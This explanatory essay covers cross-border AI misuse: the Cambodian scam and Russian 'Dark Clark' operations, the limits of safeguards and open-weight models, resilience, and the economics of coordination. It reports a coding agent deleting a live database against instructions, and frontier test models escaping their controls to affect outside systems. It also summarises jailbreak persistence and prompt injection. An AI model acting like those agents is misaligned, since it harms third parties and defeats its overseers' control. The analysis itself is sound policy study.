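# Cross-border misuse of AI and the case for international coordination

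## How AI misuse crosses borders

Cross-border AI misuse is the deliberate harmful use of an artificial intelligence system where the user, developer, victims, computers or money involved are spread across more than one country. Online fraud is a typical example. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), by the American company OpenAI, a group in Cambodia used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to support fake investments, romances and gambling schemes, and to pose as law enforcement. The messaging service WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI, which later passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

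Developers use technical safeguards to prevent or detect harm, such as training models to refuse requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. These safeguards stop only some misuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. After a safeguard fails, somebody has to warn the victims, keep the evidence and find the people responsible. Much of that work is outside the developer's power and outside any one government's territory.

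A developer or a single government can solve some parts of the problem alone. A developer can ban an account without any government's permission, and a government can warn its own citizens. The case for governance between states applies only to the parts they cannot solve alone. Governance here means rules, institutions and procedures, such as a law that obliges companies to report accidents, a government laboratory that tests models, or an agreed phone number that officials in one country can call at night to reach officials in another.

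### Misuse, malfunction and agents acting against instructions

In misuse, a person wants the harm or accepts it. In a malfunction, the user means no harm, but the system fails, for example by inventing a fact, writing flawed code or giving misleading advice. AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. They can cause a further problem by taking steps that their user or developer told them not to take.

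The boundary between a malfunction and an agent acting against instructions is blurry. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, describe how in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. That incident could count as either. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed in the summer of 2026 went further because they affected outsiders. Both companies were testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Qiao and colleagues report that OpenAI's model got round its controls and affected real infrastructure. In Anthropic's case, staff had misconfigured the test environments, and the models reached and affected systems outside them.

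In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they mean AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The summer's incidents do not by themselves refute that judgement, since the definition is demanding. But they show that much can go wrong even when a developer is able to switch a model off, because the developer may do so only after the model has broken into someone else's computer.

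Intent matters much more in court than on the first day of an incident. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so misuse gives a prosecutor a suspect, while a malfunction may yield only a careless company, and an agent that ignored its instructions may leave nobody to charge. But suppose a hospital's files start to vanish and its technicians trace the traffic to a foreign server. They cannot tell whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty product or a test gone wrong, and the developer's logs, which might settle the question, are abroad. In every case, the hospital needs someone in another country to stop the system, preserve the records and explain what happened. The definition of an AI incident that Qiao and colleagues use likewise covers harm from the development, use or failure of a system, regardless of intent.

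### Five places, and what each government can do

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, investigate and punish. Most of the difficulty arises because a state's laws can reach further than its power to enforce them. A state may outlaw conduct abroad that injures people at home, but its police may not arrest a suspect, search a house or seize a server on another state's territory unless that state agrees. In the classic case, *Lotus* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, allowed Turkey to try a French ship's officer over a fatal collision on the high seas. Turkey was able to try him because he had come ashore in Constantinople. Had he sailed home, Turkish law would still have applied, but Turkish police could not have arrested him in France without French consent.

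An AI incident can touch five kinds of place. One country may fill several of the roles, and several countries may share one.

| Place | What is there | What its government can do | What it usually cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's country | The people giving the instructions, and their devices | Search, arrest and prosecute, or choose not to | Make a foreign developer hand over its logs |
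| The developer's country | The company, its staff and its account records | Regulate the company; order it to keep or produce records | Arrest a user abroad |
| The victims' country | The damage and the witnesses | Warn the public, repair systems, open a criminal case, restrict the AI service at home | Get at either the user or the logs |
| Countries hosting the computers | Rented servers, relays, hacked machines | Seize or disconnect the machines and copy their contents | Recognise which machines matter |
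| Countries through which money moves | Records at banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze accounts and identify their holders | Connect a payment to the incident |

The countries with the power to stop cross-border AI misuse tend not to be the ones with the most reason to. The victims' country has the strongest reason to act but often the least power to do so. The user's country could stop the misuse by arresting the user, but it may not want to, particularly if the user works for its government. A country that only hosts a relay has no stake until someone asks for its help.

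### The Russian operation of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reserves that term for deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is responsible. One operation ran from Iran and the other from Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark". It involved all five kinds of place.

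The people running the influence operation mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location by relaying traffic through a computer elsewhere (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its supposed head, "Mia Clark", did not exist.

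Under the Clark name, the operators hired real researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the employees did not know they were working for Russians. It inferred who was in charge from the operators' own reports. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that these reports, produced with ChatGPT, discussed wage scales, hiring and firing. Honest researchers doing real research were a much better disguise than the one used by another Russian front, which OpenAI had exposed in August. That front, a self-described "expert community" in Israel, had published copied work under the names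 of people who never wrote it.

Alongside the centre, the operators spread fakes. In Ecuador they circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the Bolivian government denied it. In Peru, by their own account, they wrote to schools posing as Lima's education authority and got some of them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the story reached the Polish press and prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose barring people who professed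 support for Bandera from entering Poland.

This account is open to doubt because the operators were writing to impress their superiors, and OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Some of it has outside support, though. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such school event took place, and the Polish article and the Bolivian denial are public. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public life, the first it had rated at that level. The rating seems defensible as a measure of reach, but it is little evidence of how many schools took part or whether anyone changed their mind about Ukraine.

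The operators were in Russia, so only the Russian government could arrest them. OpenAI named no Russian agency, but the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman cites an investigation, based on leaked documents, that concluded Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. OpenAI could not establish that Politology ran Dark Clark. If it did, the Russian government was also the operators' employer.

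OpenAI and its records were in the United States, and the company needed no foreign permission to ban the accounts. It says it gave information to "the relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify whether they included the governments of Bolivia, Ecuador or Peru. Even after the ban, the operators kept their contacts, their methods and whatever hold they had over the centre's staff.

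The Latin American governments could rebut rumours, and Bolivia did. They could also interview the researchers, who presumably would have told them little except about Mia Clark. It is not clear that the researchers had broken any law. Whichever countries hosted the VPN relays had no particular reason to notice the traffic.

Those wages might have been the best lead, because the banks or payment services that carried them would hold names and account numbers. Investigators have alleged that two Russian companies concealed the intelligence service's role in funding Politology. Others found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and for Anthropic's Claude. Nobody has tied either finding to Dark Clark. Payment records could help with attribution, which means judging, with a stated degree of confidence, who carried out an operation. But only the governments with authority over the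 payment firms can compel them to produce those records. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, in which case the customer could be in yet another country.

Dark Clark was largely ordinary foreign interference. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI said the operation closely resembled those of the pre-AI age. Existing arrangements against foreign propaganda would cover most of what happened. The new element was that a private company in a third country held the operators' internal reports, while the affected governments had no such access of their own. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

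### When the developer has no account to ban

OpenAI could see this activity only because the operators used a model on its computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say such models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people and institutions with fewer resources. They also point out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

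If the Dark Clark operators had drafted their reports with an open-weight model on a machine in Moscow, OpenAI would have had no account to close and no logs to read, and the developer's country would no longer have been able to help. A government can set conditions before a developer in its country releases the weights, but afterward it has about as much power over a copy held abroad as any other government outside the country where the copy is. Enforcement then depends on the countries where the user, the computers or the money are located. A country that permits a release therefore makes that decision for other countries too, whether or not it consults them.

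### Voluntary commitments, treaties and ratification

Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A company can adopt a voluntary commitment quickly and adjust it as the technology changes, but it can also drop the commitment, and its competitors don't have to make one. National or regional legislation, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds only those within the lawmaker's jurisdiction.

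Agreements between states can be political or legally binding. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, recognised that particular dangers arise from the most advanced models. It expresses shared political intent but creates no legal duty. A treaty is binding under international law, and a state usually joins one in two steps. It first signs, which endorses the text and creates a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, commonly after its legislature approves. Many treaties enter into force only once a set number of states have ratified them.

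Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it, and a state may never ratify. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Signature counts, including those governments announce for new cybercrime treaties, therefore overstate how many states have taken on a treaty's duties.

Binding text is also of limited use without people and procedures to carry it out, and both are in short supply. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Countries were also behind on notifying each other of risks and rehearsing joint responses. Public information doesn't cover confidential channels between intelligence services, so the true position may be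 somewhat better.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. In the Dark Clark case, an agreement among the United States, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Poland could have let them share chat logs and bank records faster, and might have exposed the front sooner. But it would not have bound Russia, where the operators were.

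## What technical safeguards can and cannot stop

Technical safeguards have a major advantage over treaties because they work on people who never agreed to them. OpenAI did not need Russia's consent to close the Dark Clark accounts. If safeguards could stop most cross-border misuse, governments would have little need for agreements, so the case for international governance depends on the misuse that safeguards cannot stop.

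Much of the evidence comes from two scientific reviews: the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, and the *Preliminary Report* issued in July by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts. Both find the safeguards useful but inadequate. Their findings are not independent, though, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, which repeatedly cites that report.

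### Refusals and filters

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. They also collect requests that got past earlier refusals and train the model to refuse those. This makes misuse harder, but it mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the information it has learned in place. Training against an attack also requires an example of it, so developers' defenses lag behind new attacks.

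Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by leaving material such as certain virology papers out of the training data, or by retraining the finished model to suppress a skill. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering the data works better for a broad field than for a narrow behaviour, and current methods of suppressing a skill afterwards are not robust. Removing knowledge may also make the model less useful to legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge as someone trying to make a pathogen.

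Filters are separate programs that scan requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against both accidents and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get through. The harder problem is deciding how strict to make them. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are meant to cause harm. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless ones will stop 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests will be harmless, perhaps including a nurse's question about overdoses. The developer can make the filter more lenient, but then more harmful requests will get through.

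Tests suggest that refusals and filters block most individual attempts but still fail against people who keep trying. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release about an update from Bengio's team in late 2025, says sophisticated attackers succeed roughly 50% of the time within ten attempts. That would be about 7% per attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A casual user would probably give up, but an attacker with an automated script has no reason to. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so persistence may work even better than this estimate suggests.

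Bengio and colleagues plot a similar measure for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, using results reported by the developers. It covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over the period but stayed relatively high. The UN panel cites success rates of up to 84% against widely used coding agents, though this is the top of a range. All these numbers come from deliberate tests, and some of the models are now more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

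Safeguards also protect some countries better than others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A developer that tests mainly in English could easily miss such a scam.

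### Watching accounts and restricting access

Account monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses because it covers a longer period. Someone who fails nine times before succeeding leaves those failures in the logs, and the account may show a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. The developer can then ban the user and warn others.

But a banned user can open another account, go to another company or buy access from a reseller. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly blames the falling cost of attacks on "illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The model's developer may see only the reseller's account, not the attacker behind it. Monitoring also works badly when misuse looks like office work, as most of Dark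 Clark's use of ChatGPT did. Stricter enforcement catches some legitimate users, including researchers who probe models to make them safer.

A developer can also keep a model from the public and give access only to chosen organisations. In April 2026 several developers did this with models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that were unusually good at finding software flaws, so that defenders could use them first. The UN panel reports that one model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Criminals with the same tools could presumably have found many of the same flaws.

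Restricted access lasts only until someone steals the model or another developer builds an equivalent. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The restriction also leaves out many defenders. A bank in a country outside the chosen group has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software, and it had no say in who got access first. The UN panel considers access controls increasingly a matter of international policy.

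### Marking AI-made content

Developers can also mark what their models produce. A watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels, a recording's sound waves or a text's choice of words that software can detect but people usually can't. Metadata is information in a file about how it was made. Both can help social networks label synthetic content and investigators trace a fake to a particular system, but neither stops anyone from making the fake. Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove or forge the marks, and that software for spotting unmarked AI content is unreliable.

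Marking would have done little against Dark Clark. Real researchers wrote many of the centre's articles, and OpenAI mostly did not see the operators making campaign content with its models. The fake recording about La Paz's water would have carried a mark only if the operators had made it with a cooperating developer's tool and left the mark intact. Even then, the mark would have helped Bolivians only if the apps where they heard the recording checked for it.

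### When anyone can download the model

Filters, monitoring and bans require the developer to run the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open-weight models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also undo its refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

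*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adapted its models.

Once a model can be downloaded, leaving dangerous material out of its training data works better than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning, although it may also impair useful abilities. OpenAI used some techniques for resisting tampering in its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. It also fine-tuned versions of the models for harm, as an attacker would, and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability.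 That is probably the right kind of test for an open release, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. But it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, and if someone finds a better one later, OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than they used to. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Two models are a small sample, but they suggest that safeguards on a closed model delay criminals' access to similar hacking abilities by about half a year.

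Whether a release makes the world more dangerous depends on what people can already get. Researchers call the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies its marginal risk. Judging releases this way is sensible because it avoids blaming a model for giving out information that is in any library. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases add up, so a series of releases can each pass a marginal risk test while the total risk keeps growing.

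Restricting open weights also harms some countries more than others. A country that relies on a foreign company's hosted model can lose access to it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working and lets sensitive data stay in the country. Governments without a leading domestic AI developer may therefore see restrictions as a greater threat than the models.

### The argument for governance

Engineers may well improve today's weak safeguards, so that weakness doesn't by itself show that governments need to cooperate. The case for international coordination rests on five claims about what better engineering wouldn't solve.

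No provider sees a whole operation. WhatsApp noticed the Cambodian scam group, while OpenAI had the group's prompts. In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI had the operators' reports but apparently not their bank records. This is a good argument for sharing information, but companies can do some of that without a treaty, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did. Governments become necessary when a company cannot lawfully share the missing information or doesn't want to. A provider can also act on partial information. OpenAI banned the Dark Clark accounts without establishing who was behind them.

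A technical safeguard works only where someone adopts it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release openly, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes one developer that relied on its own internal framework for an open release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run some privately, but outsiders had no way to tell. Even when companies publish their frameworks, outsiders find it difficult to verify whether they follow them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*.

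This seems the strongest of the five claims, because one careless release can undo much of what careful developers achieve. But it doesn't imply that every country has to agree. The UN panel notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so a rule that both countries enforced would cover most of those models.

Nobody can recall model weights after release, which is a sound reason for the developer's government to act beforehand. Restricting a release only postpones the harm if defenders don't use the delay, so whether the government should do it depends on what defenders can fix in that time. Six months is long enough to patch a browser, but probably not long enough for a water company to replace its old control systems.

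Developers do not bear all the harm from misuse of their models. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year, saves it $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and saves fraud victims $40 million. The safeguard is well worth having, but the company would lose $7 million by adopting it. Liability law can shift some of the victims' losses to the company, though a victim in Peru would find it hard to sue in California. It is less clear how much this distorts real decisions. Bengio and colleagues mention the argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk management. But the developers that held back their best hacking models in April gave up revenue, so concern for others, reputation or fear of regulation must have influenced them.

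Engineers can estimate how often a filter will fail, but that estimate doesn't settle how many failures are acceptable. Somebody has to decide how many legitimate users, such as nurses, to block in order to stop one more fraudster. The UN panel says that developers currently define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Leaving that choice to a company is hard to defend when many of the people at risk live abroad and can't vote for the government that regulates it.

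Governments disagree about acceptable risk too, and many are poorly placed to judge it. According to the panel, even most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A sceptic can fairly argue that governance is at least as unproven as the safeguards.

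### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email can be used for marketing or fraud. They think it makes more sense to stop the fraud later, with email scanners and browser warnings, for example. They favour resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting who can obtain powerful models. In their view, such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies, where one failure could affect a great many people.

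The International AI Safety Report divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting. Against a cyberattack, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that an intruder cannot reach everything, keep offline backups and report incidents so that others learn from them. These measures don't depend on which model the attacker used or whether its developer cooperates, so they also work against attacks that use open-weight models.

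The NCSC's experience gives this view considerable support. Martin reports that, in November 2026, the agency described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, but said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agents searched more thoroughly, learned from failure faster and cost little to run, but they gave the typical attacker no new capability.

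However, the agency was describing attacks it had seen, and it said that current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Quieter attacks would be less likely to appear in its sample, and it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Organisations also don't always prevent the attacks they could. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for far too long. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) attributes Britain's exposure to "tech on the cheap". David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

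The evidence changed a week later, when OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that the AI Security Institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or machines practise attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in this one, so the models had to find their own way in. An organisation that installs every available update can still be open to an attacker who finds a flaw its software supplier doesn't know about.

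The models' success on a cyber range makes the autumn's attacks, which mostly used cheaper tools, a less reliable guide to next year's, though it does not show that the models could defeat a real company with alert staff. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, people will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

In response, the NCSC still advised organisations to build resilience by reducing what they expose to the internet and installing updates within hours. This advice fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position quite well, except that patching within hours is far beyond what many organisations manage now. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had already warned of a surge of urgent updates. Attackers can learn from each update roughly where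 the flaw was, so organisations that install it late may be worse off than before its release.

Outside cybersecurity, the evidence for resilience is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harm. Backups do not help someone who has sent their savings to a romance scammer in Cambodia. Media literacy might have made a few Peruvian schools more suspicious of a letter from the education authority, though the exact number is unknown.

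### Whether spreading defences needs governance

Governments can do much of this work at home, without a treaty. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, tells organisations to apply minimum security standards and patch promptly. Companies also spread some defences worldwide without government help. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix protects users in every country as soon as their browsers update.

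Other defences work badly unless countries adopt them together. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, but a buyer turned away by one company may be able to order from a supplier in a country without screening. A developer and its home government can also effectively decide which foreign hospitals and power grids get early access to the best defensive models. The UN panel considers the global South especially exposed because it relies on foreign software and has limited capacity to withstand attacks. Governments there need funding for better defences as well as international agreement.

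Resilience needs some international governance, but of a kind that countries can agree on more easily. A country can fund another's cyber defences or share a screening standard without giving up a technology or trusting a rival to give it up too. The main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether governments should also hold back some models, especially open-weight ones.

Whether better defences can replace restrictions probably depends on the harm. For most fraud and hacking, they look like a good substitute, because victims can recover at least partly and defenders can learn from each attack. But a pathogen designed with AI could spread before anyone had a vaccine. The UN panel says that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. If the risk is large, a six-month delay before everyone has access to the relevant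 abilities could help a great deal, provided that governments use the time to prepare.

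## Why countries acting separately do too little

Preparing for dangerous AI capabilities costs money, and much of the benefit goes to people abroad. If the British government pays engineers to repair a flaw in widely used software, hospitals in Peru become safer too, although Peru paid nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because one country's use of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can exclude those who didn't pay. Each country can therefore hope that someone else will pay, which economists call free riding.

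A safety measure might cost $20 million and be worth $5 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $30 million, but a country that bought it alone would lose $15 million. Within a country, the government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. There is no world government to do the same, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Countries are free to stay out of a treaty, so it works only if they find it worthwhile to join and comply.

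Countries do supply some public goods without a treaty. If the measure were worth $25 million to one of the ten, that country would probably buy it and the rest would benefit for free. A private American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, which health workers now use around the world. How badly separate action fails depends on how much each country gains and how their efforts combine.

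### Sum, best effort and weakest link

Economists traditionally assumed that a group enjoys the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets only the largest. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, the group gets 15 under a sum, 2 under weakest-link and 8 under best-shot. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods in much the same way and calls the best-shot kind "single best efforts".

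A defensive AI tool is a good example of a best effort. One country could build a system that finds and repairs flaws in common software, then give it to everyone. A second, worse tool would add little. But Hirshleifer found that undersupply is more severe for a best effort than for a sum, even though a single contributor is enough. The country that pays has little reason to consider other countries' needs, so it may leave out software that mainly poorer countries use. Medical research has had this problem. Barrett's chapter cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people.

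The country may also keep the tool to itself. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives governments a reason not to share it with competitors.

Police work against online fraud is closer to a sum, because each scam centre that the police close reduces the total amount of fraud, whichever country it was in. Most governments will do some of this work for their own citizens' sake, but too little, because many of the victims live elsewhere. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security and derives an extreme version in which the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free rides. Governments rarely do nothing, but the model explains why a few countries may do most of the work.

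Containing a dangerous open-weight model is a weakest-link problem. If nine countries forbid its release and a tenth permits it, people in all ten can download it. The usual example outside AI is eradicating a disease, which fails if the disease survives in one country. Varian's model implies that when countries have different costs, adding more of them to an agreement makes containment less reliable, because the country with the highest costs determines how safe everyone is.

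### When everyone has to take part

Undersupply should be milder in weakest-link cases, according to Hirshleifer. A country gains nothing by free riding if its own absence destroys the benefit. However, a country may do its part and get nothing because another country didn't.

Suppose that each of *n* countries must pay a cost *c* to act, and that each gains a benefit *b* only if all of them act. A government thinks that each of the other countries will act with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that all the others act is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times, so acting pays when

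*b* × *p*^(*n*−1) > *c*

Let *b* be 100 and *c* be 40. If ten countries all act, each ends up 60 better off. But if a government is 95% confident that each of the other nine will act, the chance that all nine do is 63%, and it should expect to gain about 23 by acting. At 90% confidence, the chance falls to 39%, and it should expect to lose about 1.

| Countries that must act | Confidence in each other country needed for acting to pay | Expected net gain at 95% confidence | Expected net gain at 90% confidence |
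|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 80% | 41 | 26 |
| 10 | 90% | 23 | −1 |
| 20 | 95% | −2 | −26 |

In the ten-country case, when confidence in the others drops from 95% to 90%, every government still wants the benefit and would still contribute if it were sure the others would. Assurance about what others will do can therefore matter as much as goodwill. A treaty can provide some of that assurance by taking effect only once all ten countries have ratified it, so that no country contributes while others hesitate. Members would still need a way to check that the others comply.

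Acting first and in public also helps. In Varian's weakest-link model, if one participant moves first and the other can see its move, they settle on the best outcome that either could have reached voluntarily. A country that restricts dangerous releases in secret gives up this advantage.

The formula treats countries' decisions as independent, so it probably underestimates the expected gain when countries follow each other's lead. In the extreme case, the nine other countries would all act or all refuse together. Then 90% confidence that one would act would mean 90% confidence that all nine would, and the expected net gain would be 50 instead of −1. Persuading one influential government might do more than persuading several that nobody copies.

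More assurance won't help if a country cannot act or gains too little from doing so. If one of the ten would benefit by only 30, it will refuse to pay 40 even when it is certain the others will pay. The other nine could solve this by giving it a little over 10 between them, far less than the 60 each stands to gain. Weak states may need practical help as well as money. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that this gives every country a reason to support the stability of the others.

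Still, countries are sometimes slow to make even very good bargains. The eradication of smallpox depended on help for countries that could not eliminate the disease themselves. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost, yet the campaign had trouble raising money, contrary to what theory predicted. An AI agreement with much less certain benefits would be unlikely to win support more easily.

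### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments in the worked example know exactly what they must do to avoid the harm. With AI, they may agree that some level of capability would be disastrous but not know what that level is. Economists have studied this kind of uncertainty in experiments about climate change.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, so even a cheap chip returned only half its price to its buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, however, every member lost €15. An equal share of the 150 was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. The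 instructions did not mention climate change.

When the students knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought only 77, and nine of the ten bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The tenth had a 7% chance but also suffered the loss. These students had proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, but 82% of them bought less than they had pledged.

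One more chip is worth much less when nobody knows the threshold. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last student can spend €6 to avoid losing €15. If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so the buyer loses money on it even though the group as a whole would gain €2.

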